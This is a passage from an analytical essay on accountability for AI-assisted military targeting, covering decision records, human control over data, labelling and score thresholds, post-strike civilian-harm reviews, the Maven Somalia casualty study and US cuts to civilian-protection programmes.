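Some writers think good records could make AI-supported decisions easier to examine than purely human ones. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that human judgement under stress has always been opaque, shaped by fear, time pressure and imperfect memory. Software can list the information it processed and the options it ruled out, which few officers could do from memory.

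*Brain API* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its designers wrote six questions that an auditor might ask about an automated decision. A full decision record contained the answers to all six on average, and an ordinary log of approvals and refusals contained the answers to two. The comparison favours the designers' own system, since they chose the questions. Still, the log recorded only one proposal and one verdict, so it could not show what the alternatives had been.

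A complete record can still be false. The architecture in *Five-Plane* protects its records cryptographically so that later changes are visible, and the paper concludes that the system cannot lose track of its decisions. But this protection cannot reveal that an entry was false when someone made it. If the analyst ticks a box confirming that she checked a recent photograph, the record will preserve the tick whether or not she looked. Brandes argues that no check on the record alone can detect this. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a second record kept by someone the decision-maker does not control. For the photograph, the image archive's log of who opened which images would do.

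Automatic checks miss simpler faults too. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions, each with a single defect. A standard format check caught the 51 that lacked a required main field and passed the other 113, including some with empty answers.

The reasons given for a decision are the part of the record most likely to become a formality. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes examined 25 of these explanations, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of coding. Still, officers who must justify hundreds of strikes a week would face the same temptation to paste in a standard sentence.

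Staff may also change their behaviour to protect themselves. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, mostly in business. Twenty-three reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. However, 58 respondents had seen their organisation change, and 50 of them called the change positive. None of the respondents risked prosecution over what they wrote down, but an officer might. Where recklessness is a crime, a note that the phone match looked old is evidence against whoever approved the strike. An officer who understands this may mention the doubt to a colleague instead of writing it down.

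If the frozen copy for one target took two gigabytes, 1,000 targets a day would fill about 730 terabytes in a year, which a large military can afford. Staff time is scarcer than storage. One minute of writing for each target would take almost 17 hours of work a day, or about 7% of the total time of ten review teams working around the clock. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on decisions to kill people, though commanders under pressure will be tempted to cut it first.

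Security is a more serious objection. A full record would reveal informants, the limits of the army's surveillance and the exact score at which the system classifies a lorry as a missile carrier. An enemy who stole it would learn how to stay below that score. The risk justifies encrypting the records, storing them apart from the targeting system and restricting who can open them, but it is a weak reason not to keep them, because the targeting system already holds most of the same secrets while it is in use.

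The last objection to logs is that tracing a decision does not hold anyone accountable for it. Filler makes this distinction but does not see it as an argument against logs, because a commander's superiors need evidence to hold the commander to account. He attributes any gap in accountability to the choices of institutions, not to the technology. That claim is too strong when the evidence no longer exists, but it fits when all the records survive and nobody with authority acts on them.

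A full record would show the investigator that the shed reached the analyst's screen only because someone had lowered the threshold in April. It would also show the time of the change and the account that made it. She would still have to find out whether that person was allowed to make the change and who was responsible for the results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in software agents that act for companies, where technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. An army has to assign that responsibility before anyone changes the threshold.

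## Human control over data selection and model configuration

Deciding who may change a threshold is one part of lifecycle control, in which people make decisions and carry out checks at every stage of a system's development and use, not only when they authorize a strike. The argument for this is that by the time a commander sees a name, other people have already decided what data the army collects, which examples the model learns from, and how weak a match can be and still appear on the screen. She can't see these decisions when she approves strikes one at a time. Some of these decisions settle questions that the law leaves to human judgment, such as who counts as a fighter.

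Ekelhof (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, after talking to more than fifty military practitioners. She thought software that sorts intelligence could matter as much as the machine that fires, which was the focus of the debate about autonomous weapons, because the software affects which targets reach the approved list. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that 85% to 90% of targeting is intelligence work. This is one person's estimate of their own profession's importance, but it fits the targeting cycle, in which analysts do most of the work before anyone asks for approval.

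Wolf argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage at which a civilian could be listed by mistake. Otherwise an army could meet the duty by carefully establishing that a factory was a lawful target, even if its pilots then bombed from too high to tell it from the civilian factories nearby. He also quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal's view that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system", a duty that begins before there is any particular target. The verification duty doesn't apply to a contractor who labels pictures, but planners have to find out how the contractor labelled them.

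### From raw data to a fielded system

Suppose an army wants software that lists the fighters of an armed group in one province. The group also runs the province's police, clinics and tax office.

The army first selects data from its phone records, drone video and a captured payroll. The phone records cover towns better than villages, and the army flies its drones where it already expects trouble, so the system will have the most data on people the army already suspects. When Ekelhof wrote, analysts could process only 10% to 15% of American drone video, so a program that selects which clips they watch would largely determine what they know.

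Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that most battlefield data shows combat and lawful targets, and that the red cross and other protected emblems seem to be missing from the training data or to be treated only as background. Outsiders can't confirm this because armies keep their training data secret, but it is plausible. Aid workers often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, use radios heavily and stay in touch with armed groups to avoid being shot at. A model trained on few examples of aid convoys could easily mistake one for a military convoy.

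Next, people label the data. The payroll names 3,000 people, some of whom carry rifles while others direct traffic or file tax returns. If a hurried labeller marks them all as "member", the model learns to recognise the group's employees and will rate a tax clerk as a good match. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test answers come from the same payroll. Wolf calls the decision about which classes of people an army may lawfully attack "legal qualification", and he sees little sign that states use AI for it. That may be true of the formal decision, but a careless label can lead the model to flag anyone on the payroll even if the lawyers approved attacks on fighters only.

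People who train a targeting model must decide which signs can stand in for the legal test. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features that tend to go with them. A uniform is usually a good proxy. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used proxies such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Such signs can become less reliable during a war, because families who flee bombing also change phones and addresses.

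A model can also learn a proxy that nobody chose. In Wolf's example, most of the targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The model may then treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a fighter. If the army uses the model where civilians also belong to that group, it will wrongly flag many of them as fighters.

This is one reason to test a system on the population where the army will use it. Just Security calls for combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region, to sign a statement that testers have validated the system for local civilians and aid organisations. It also calls for pass-or-fail tests to check that the software does not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers.

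The article supports its case with two strikes on families whose members had been loading water containers into cars. One was the 2021 strike in Kabul, and the other was an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. The article suggests that software trained on old car bombings may have flagged both cars. Nobody has shown that software played a part in either strike, so they only illustrate the danger of relying on old patterns.

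An emblem test is worth having, though it would do little to protect an ordinary car or a school. It would also need many images. A system that misses one emblem in 100 has a 61% chance of getting through a 50-image test without a miss (0.99^50). Testers would need about 300 images without a miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 1%.

Lawyers may also have to review the system before the army adopts it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. This requirement clearly applies to autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear whether it also applies to decision-support systems, and states have not addressed the question systematically. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that software integrated into a weapon platform is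 a "means" of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use weapons is a "method".

The second half of that argument is very broad, since maps and weather forecasts also influence how forces use weapons. A narrower rule would require a review when the software's output determines whom or what staff consider attacking. Lawyers would then review the practice of putting everyone who scores above 80 on a target list, and an army that lowered the threshold to 60 would have changed the practice and would need a new review. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, so outsiders would seldom know whether it had carried one out.

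The army connects the system to others when fielding it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish draw on four years of work by a NATO research group and warn that people can lose control over linked systems even if they control each one separately. They want armies to reassess a system whenever they link it to another, retrain its model or move it to a new setting. A test in one headquarters may be of little use in another. A Pentagon official told Ekelhof that each regional command had its own software architecture and could develop its own tools for it.

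The table shows one workable way to divide these decisions.

| Stage | What somebody decides | Owner | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Which people and places the system can see | Intelligence chief | Look for districts and groups with little data | Sources, dates and known gaps |
| Labelling | Who counts as a fighter | Legal adviser | Have a second person label a sample without seeing the first labels | The definition, and cases where labellers disagreed |
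| Training | Which signs stand in for the legal test | Head of the development programme | Compare error rates by sex, district and ethnic group | Data version and the proxies in use |
| Configuration | How many wrong names to accept for each extra fighter | Operational commander | Investigate a sample of the names a change would add | Old and new settings, reason and expected errors |
| Local testing | Whether earlier results hold here | Operational commander, advised by independent testers | Include local clinics, aid convoys and schools | Place, date, sample size and misses |
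| Legal review | Whether the army may lawfully use the system this way | Ministry lawyers | Compare the planned use with the test results | Conditions of use |
| Fielding | Whether staff and linked systems can cope | Operational commander | Run an exercise with planted errors | Who may change which setting |
| Updates | Whether the system in use is still the one people tested | A named configuration officer | Repeat a fixed set of tests before release | Version, approver and how to go back |

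Some of these assignments are debatable. The legal adviser owns the definition of a fighter because it is a legal question, though intelligence staff would have to apply it to 3,000 people. The commander owns the threshold because setting it means weighing civilian lives against military gain, which is not an engineering question.

### A threshold moved from 80 to 60

The finished system scores people from 1 to 100 and lists everyone who scores at least 80. The list has 400 names, and 10% of them are wrong. Headquarters wants more targets, so an officer lowers the minimum to 60. The change adds 600 people who match less well, and 40% of those names are wrong.

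| Score | Names | Fighters | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and above | 400 | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| 60 to 79 | 600 | 360 | 240 | 40% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 28% |

The officer can truthfully report that the system now finds twice as many fighters, but it also produces seven times as many wrong names. A commander who reviews one file at a time will not know either fact unless someone gives her the totals.

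Even the 28% error rate understates how inaccurate the added names are, because it includes the 400 names the army already had. Of the 600 names the officer chose to add, 40% are wrong, compared with 10% on the original list. The men added therefore have, on average, a 60% chance of being fighters, and few commanders would be comfortable approving a strike on a man described to them in those terms.

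Reviewers are unlikely to remove enough of the additional errors. To bring the share of wrong names on the approved list back to 10%, they would have to reject 200 of the 280 wrong names without rejecting any fighters. If the staff stayed the same size, they would also have 60% less time for each name.

The army could have found this out by checking a small sample. If analysts had thoroughly investigated 50 of the 600 new names before the change took effect and found 20 wrong, the true share of wrong names among all 600 would probably lie between 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is more than twice the original error rate. A sample drawn from the earlier list can't be used to estimate the error rate among the new names. For example, the 90% accuracy that reportedly persuaded Israeli officers to stop checking Lavender's list would not have applied to names added later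 by lowering the threshold.

### What each framework would have required

Several frameworks cover human control across a system's lifecycle, and most were first developed for autonomous weapons. They differ considerably in what they would have required of the officer who lowered the threshold.

Ekelhof locates human control in the targeting process as a whole and points out that a decision at one stage limits the people at later stages. On her approach, somebody should have asked how 600 extra names would affect the reviewers. She does not specify who should have asked or what answer should have stopped the change.

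The diagram of control points from the UN weapons talks, which Holland Michel criticises, has the same weakness. Britain's 2020 version, known as the "sunrise" diagram, arranges example activities around six stages of a weapon's life, with wider influences such as regulation in an outer layer. An army could agree with the whole diagram and still let the officer change the setting alone.

Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum designed a grid that is harder to satisfy. It has three layers, for governance, for people working with the technology, and for the technology itself, each divided into the periods before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish give examples for its boxes. During deployment, these include rapid retesting when someone refines or adapts the system, and recording who is responsible for its effects. The officer would therefore have needed a new test and a record of who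 was responsible. The grid also makes gaps easier to see. During operations, for instance, Dutch forces had a detailed targeting process but no independent body overseeing it. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published a lifecycle framework for defence systems that similarly follows human decisions from stage to stage.

The NATO research says most about what the user needs. It lists six dimensions of human control:

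- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to decide and step in
- an adequate understanding of the situation
- an adequate understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The research group turned these into draft requirements that engineers could test. One of them obliges the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project is meant to replace the bracketed words with its own figure, which is sensible because an air-defence crew and a targeting cell need different amounts of time. The result of the test depends on that figure, and the new threshold would have passed if nobody had supplied one. If the army had required at least 30 minutes for each name and its reviewers had 40 before the change, the new threshold would have failed,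 because it would have left them only 16.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the concept of control with command. Control here means a person's direct oversight of a machine and ability to intervene. Under command, the machine acts by itself within the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired result, much as a trusted subordinate would. The paper is about robots, but the idea also applies quite well to decision support. A commander could order that no more than one in ten names on a list may be wrong and leave the settings to her staff. That limit would have ruled out the officer's change, whatever the numerical setting.

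Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, whose commander wants to hear about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour and the radio link fails, but the vehicle goes ahead because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier. The commander approves afterwards, and they count this as command working properly. That is probably right for an ambulance, but a targeting system that exceeded its error limit to serve the wider purpose of the campaign would be dangerous, so such limits have to be absolute in targeting. Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to rest on the controls and norms of the whole team, but individuals would still need duties of their own because a court can't imprison a team.

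Another proposal from 2026 builds legal rules into the software. Blycha and colleagues would register each AI system to an identified legal person and attach machine-readable legal documents to it. A component they call a "legal interlock" would check each act against those documents and record the result. If an act fell outside the system's authority, the interlock would block it or refer it to a person. The proposal is mainly meant for commercial agents, but a targeting system could use the same mechanism to reject a threshold of 60 until an authorised commander signed for it.

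Of these frameworks, only the interlock would have physically stopped the officer from making the change at midnight. But it would allow a setting of 60 as well as 80 once the right person had signed. It can enforce who decides and what they must look at first, such as the results for the 50 sampled names. Someone must still judge whether two wrong names for every three fighters is acceptable, because no one can write that judgment into the software in advance for every operation.

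### Diluted responsibility

If several people share responsibility for eight stages, the commander may feel responsible for only a fraction of the outcome. She can point to the testers' report, the testers to the lawyers' conditions, and the lawyers to the data they received. Ekelhof shares Holland Michel's worry that nobody may end up accountable, but adds that spreading decisions out gives people more chances to catch a mistake.

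Responsibility doesn't have to be divided among the people involved. The legal adviser is fully responsible for a bad definition, and the commander for ordering a strike without feasible checks. The commander's duty to take precautions doesn't shrink because somebody else also had a duty. Naming one owner for each decision keeps these duties separate, but an owner who lacks the authority or time to say no would be in another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

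The commander also needs to make one decision that covers all the stages. Before an operation, she could either refuse the system or accept it in writing, along with its settings, test results and limits. If she accepted it, she could reasonably rely on the testers' figures unless she had cause to doubt them, but she couldn't disclaim responsibility for the configuration. This would formally establish who is accountable for what. It might not change how responsible people feel when many colleagues have signed before them, which affects how carefully they check.

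### Commanders who cannot judge models

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control first of all on knowledge, and expects both the operator and the commander to understand a weapon's functions and effects thoroughly. Few commanders could understand a model with billions of parameters that well. Putting those who can't in charge of the threshold may just add another approval given without judgment.

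The commander needs the error figures, not the mathematics behind them, which is also the answer to Jenks's similar objection. An engineer can tell her that the new threshold would add 360 fighters and about 240 other people, but has no special competence to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable. The commander is trained, and legally required, to make that kind of decision.

A commander will need help judging whether the accuracy figures are reliable. Armies already have a model in the legal advisers that Additional Protocol I requires states to make available to commanders, who are not expected to be lawyers. Boardman and McNeish include expert advice on AI among the measures for use during deployment. An adviser who could explain that the testers had measured accuracy in another province, or with labels from the same payroll, would help a commander more than a short course on neural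 networks. The adviser should not work for the supplier or be judged by the number of targets.

### Updates that outrun review

Reviews take months, but a supplier may replace a model several times a year, analysts add data every day, and a unit can adjust a filter in seconds. If an army repeated the full review after every change, it would always be reviewing a version of the system it no longer used.

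Not every change can be held for review. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre and then leave, with local people starting to return within a week. Delaying the correction that takes the hospital off the target list could kill patients, and the Minab strike has shown what can happen when a correction never reaches the target database. A better rule treats changes according to their effect. A correction that removes a target can take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, since the worst likely result is a missed military opportunity. A change that adds targets, such as a lower threshold, should wait until somebody has checked a sample of the new targets.

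When an army updates a model, it can run the old and new versions overnight on the same 5,000 test cases and have people examine only the cases on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 3%, a small team could examine those 150 cases within days. The comparison won't find mistakes that both versions share, so the army still needs a full review from time to time, and certainly before it uses the system in a new war.

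All this assumes that the army decides when a model is updated. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) includes that power in "decision sovereignty", along with the power to replace a model, go back to an earlier one or keep a fixed version. Without such powers, it argues, a human can remain nominally in the loop while an outside supplier in effect determines the available options. The Pentagon seems to have had much of this control over Claude, but an army that rents a model running on a supplier's servers would have to secure the same powers by contract.

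### What only the last check can see

A model may correctly identify a man as a fighter, but by the time of the strike he may have surrendered or been wounded, or he may be at dinner with relatives. Testing the model months earlier can't settle what a commander should do about him that night. Wolf accepts this limit and writes that precautions can reduce harm to civilians but can't entirely prevent it.

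Early control can't replace careful approval, but it changes how many errors reviewers have to catch. If they spot half of the wrong names, they will miss 20 on the original list of 400 and 140 on the list of 1,000. Ekelhof cites research on American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan that found reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just on the aircraft. Drones are a different technology from AI-supported targeting, but much of the decision-making is the same.

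Only earlier checks can catch information missing from the final reviewer's display. She can reject a wrong name the system shows her, but if someone's filter has removed a clinic from her map, nothing on the screen will prompt her to look for it.

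## Review after the strike

If a filter has removed a clinic from the map, a strike on the clinic may be the first sign of the error. What the army looks for afterwards determines whether anyone finds the error. American forces conduct four kinds of inquiry after an attack.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What starts it | What it asks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment | Targeting and intelligence staff | The strike itself | Did the attack have the intended effect? | A second strike |
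| Civilian-harm assessment | A cell at the regional command | A report of harm, from inside or outside the military | Did the attack kill or injure civilians, and why? | Acknowledgement, payment, new procedures |
| Administrative inquiry | An officer whom a commander appoints | Possible misconduct, or a case too complex for an assessment | What went wrong, and who was at fault? | Reprimand or removal from command, if the commander agrees |
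| Criminal investigation | Military detectives, such as the Army's Criminal Investigation Division | A suspected crime | Is there evidence of an offence? | Court martial and prison |

A damage assessment can record a mistaken strike as a success. In the warehouse case, pictures would show a burnt-out building, and staff would report that they had destroyed an ammunition store. If the army later trained a model on such reports, it would learn to classify flour warehouses as ammunition stores.

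Civilian-harm assessments are supposed to find these mistakes. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), explains that the cell compares strike records and video with accounts from journalists, aid groups and local people, then decides whether civilian casualties "more likely than not" resulted. This test is sensible for one incident but can understate the total. For example, if ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, about four of them should be true, but none would be included in the official count.

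The system also depends heavily on outsiders. In spring 2025, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen in seven weeks. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, reports in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that the military accepted that three of the strikes had harmed civilians. Airwars had referred all three. The military counted 153 dead, while Airwars had counted at least 224 in at least 30 incidents. Central Command was still assessing 15 more incidents in February 2026.

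The assessors did not interview witnesses or visit any of the three sites, because the area was contested. For a strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two figures. The text is probably wrong, because the total of 153 matches the table. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants this strike and one on the port of Ras Isa investigated as possible war crimes, a question that a civilian-harm assessment does not examine.

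### When an old mistake counts against a commander

An inquiry can change a commander's legal position in the next strike. If it finds that analysts knowingly passed homes on as targets, their commander has reason to know of their crimes once the report reaches headquarters.

If the assessment finds only that the software matches people to the wrong addresses, command responsibility does not apply, but the commander can no longer claim he had no reason to doubt an address. The law may now require, as a precaution, an extra check that once seemed unnecessary.

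Other forces' strikes can provide a warning too. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) points out that the Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same Saada detention complex with an American weapon a few years before the 2025 strike, and concludes that the US military had reason to know that civilians would fill the site. The earlier strike was a reason to check for civilians, but it doesn't show what information the officers had when they approved the 2025 strike.

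The law of war obliges states to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces and to prosecute where appropriate. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior's duty to punish requires at least establishing the facts or reporting the matter to someone who can. A general who ignores a credible report of a massacre may therefore be criminally liable.

Neither rule clearly requires an inquiry into every civilian death, because an honest mistake is not a war crime. But an army often can't tell whether a mistake was honest until someone investigates. Human rights law imposes a broader duty to investigate. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed Abdul Hanan's two young sons and dozens of other people. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents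 were present. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had met it. A state can meet this duty without convicting anyone if its investigation is adequate.

The United States does not accept that its main human rights treaty obligations apply abroad, so its wider promise to assess civilian harm rests mostly on domestic law and policy. Under the Čelebići standard, this gives commanders an incentive to assess less harm, because they will then receive fewer warnings that could later count against them.

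### Looking for the same error elsewhere

When software proposed the target of a mistaken strike, the inquiry should look beyond that strike because the same fault may have produced other wrong targets, whereas an inquiry into an informant's mistake can often stop at one. For example, a captain may have bombed a house because a model matched the intelligence to the wrong address. If the army finds that the same matching rule produced 300 targets, and that forces have already struck 120 of them, it should not strike the other 180 until staff have checked their addresses. It should also reopen the 120 strikes, even if nobody has complained about them. If a check of 30 of those strikes found three wrong addresses, about 12 of the 120 probably hit the wrong place, though so small a sample leaves a wide margin of error.

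Engineers may be able to switch off the faulty rule and leave the rest of the system running. If they can't isolate the fault, the commander has to suspend the system for that kind of target.

The military can't review the software's role in a strike if it doesn't know whether the software was used. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first found "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was AI-assisted.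 Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

An army can easily fix the gap by adding a question to the form, provided that it has kept a record of the decision. Reviewers should also record near misses, which are wrong recommendations that someone caught in time. If software makes 20 wrong recommendations and analysts catch 16, the other four lead to strikes, and outsiders may report deaths from only one of those strikes. Reviewing the near misses as well as the reported deaths would give the army 17 cases to learn from instead of one.

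Analysts need some protection to report their own mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. An army could offer similar terms for near misses, but not for strikes that killed someone.

### Maven's first two years in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, is the most direct public attempt to measure what AI targeting did to civilians. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Project Maven reached an air base in Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures, and the last two rows below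 are derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because it is based on roughly nine such strikes in the first period and 31 in the second. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

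The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let less senior officers approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes, and more deaths in each, even without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate them from the rest.

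Maven may still have contributed, since the military wanted it to find more targets faster. Bot Mutiny also reports Manson's finding that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, although that figure may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had collected much of their training video. A somewhat better test would compare the months of 2017 when the looser rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived to the months after it arrived, though the number of strikes would be small.

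The study counts against a simple version of the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians. Deaths rose after Maven arrived, and nothing in the public record shows that they would have risen more without it. The military's own reviews could not have settled the question, because reviewers had almost no acknowledged errors to trace back to a model. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

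In 2025, Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm with its strike announcements, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). DeCamp counts 106 strikes that the command acknowledged in Somalia between January and early December 2026.

### The American programme and its cuts

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, after years of reporting on civilian deaths in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. A 2023 instruction turned much of the plan into standing policy. Specialists at the regional commands were to help planners understand civilian life around a target, and assessment cells were to investigate harm in a consistent way. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train staff and share lessons.

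Hegseth cut the civilian protection programme in 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that he first gave senior commanders three options, all of them cuts. Nine chose the one that kept the most staff, and two refused all three. Central Command wanted to keep its full team of 16 and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

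The Center went from 40 people to nine. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments, and that its staff could not investigate the Minab strike. The assistant could help a small team with its backlog. Losing the database may matter more, because staff need records of many incidents to notice that several strikes share a fault. If the assistant relied on the same intelligence as the original targeting, it could also repeat the mistake.

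It is hard to say how many deaths the cuts caused. Singh and Ali (2026) report that the Pentagon's count of civilians killed rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025, but three strikes in one month account for all the 2025 deaths, and the Yemen campaign was far larger than anything the year before. The programme was also unfinished when Hegseth cut it. Thompson and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, who found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives and might be breaching a policy that federal law requires it to have.

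By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### A compulsory pause

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that Congress should remove commanders' discretion over when to suspend an AI system. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would require suspending the system involved from comparable missions. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, some of which halt new releases when a service fails more often than they allow. The Red Cross has similarly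 recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

The obvious military objection is that a suspension would slow operations. Hudson himself writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have affected nearly the whole campaign. An enemy could invent civilian deaths to trigger a pause, or use the pause to move its missiles. Staff might also make more mistakes without the software.

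The Minab strike shows another problem with suspending a whole system. The school's database entry was wrong before Maven existed, so switching Maven off would have left that entry, and any others like it, uncorrected. A pause aimed at the suspected fault would have done more good. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on every fixed target whose entry nobody had recently confirmed, whatever software had proposed it.

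Such a pause might be only a modest burden. If 150 of 1,000 daily targets fell into that group and each needed a 20-minute check against a new photograph, the checks would take 50 hours, about a fifth of the daily capacity of ten review teams working around the clock. The other 850 strikes could go ahead. The rule would still need an exception for imminent attacks, such as a mobile launcher about to fire.

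Speed also has drawbacks that the objection leaves out. A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed to gain an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians". Central Command also argued on military grounds, in its memo about its 16 specialists, that misidentified targets make operations less efficient.

A credible sign of an error that other targets could share should trigger the rule, and near misses should count. The number of deaths is a poor trigger because a missile that veers off course can kill 80 people without any fault in the targeting model, while a strike that kills one person may result from a fault that affects hundreds of targets. The audit also needs its own timetable. If a suspension had to last until the findings were public, the one after Minab would already have lasted nine months.

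Any automatic pause gives commanders a reason not to find civilian harm, so someone outside the command that ordered the strike would have to decide whether the pause had been triggered. That person would need access to classified records and would have to publish at least a summary. Just Security notes that none of the recent Senate bills on military AI covers post-strike reviews of harm that AI contributed to.

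### What victims receive

Lawyers distinguish reparation, which a state owes for breaking the law, from amends, which it can offer whether or not the strike was lawful. Thompson and colleagues point out that armies so rarely admit to wrongdoing that amends are often all a family can hope for. Under the 2023 American instruction, amends can include an acknowledgement, a condolence payment, medical care and repairs, and commanders are to consult the people affected where practicable.

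In practice, families often receive much less. The military decided that payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three Yemen strikes it accepted. Britain paid £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, or about £4,800 a case. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had offered an apology and compensation to victims of a 2016 air strike on a university building in Mosul.

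A military can take years to acknowledge all the civilians killed in a strike. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman named Luul and her young daughter Mariam. The military admitted their deaths in 2019. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied new information, it accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The Intercept (2023) obtained the internal investigation, which the family had never seen. It found that the forces had followed standard procedures. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* describes relatives in Mogadishu still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them about an apology and compensation.

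Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence almost a year after his death, but it did not explain the strike. His brother told Airwars that the US military had paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent had offered about £141 towards repairs to their house. Central Command could pay the family without knowing whether Maven had selected the target, but it could not fully explain his death without knowing that.

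## Which duties states have accepted

States have accepted very few duties specific to software that recommends targets. The law of war applies to every strike that such software supports, but most rules that mention AI either concern weapons that fire by themselves or are not binding.

### The Pentagon's directive

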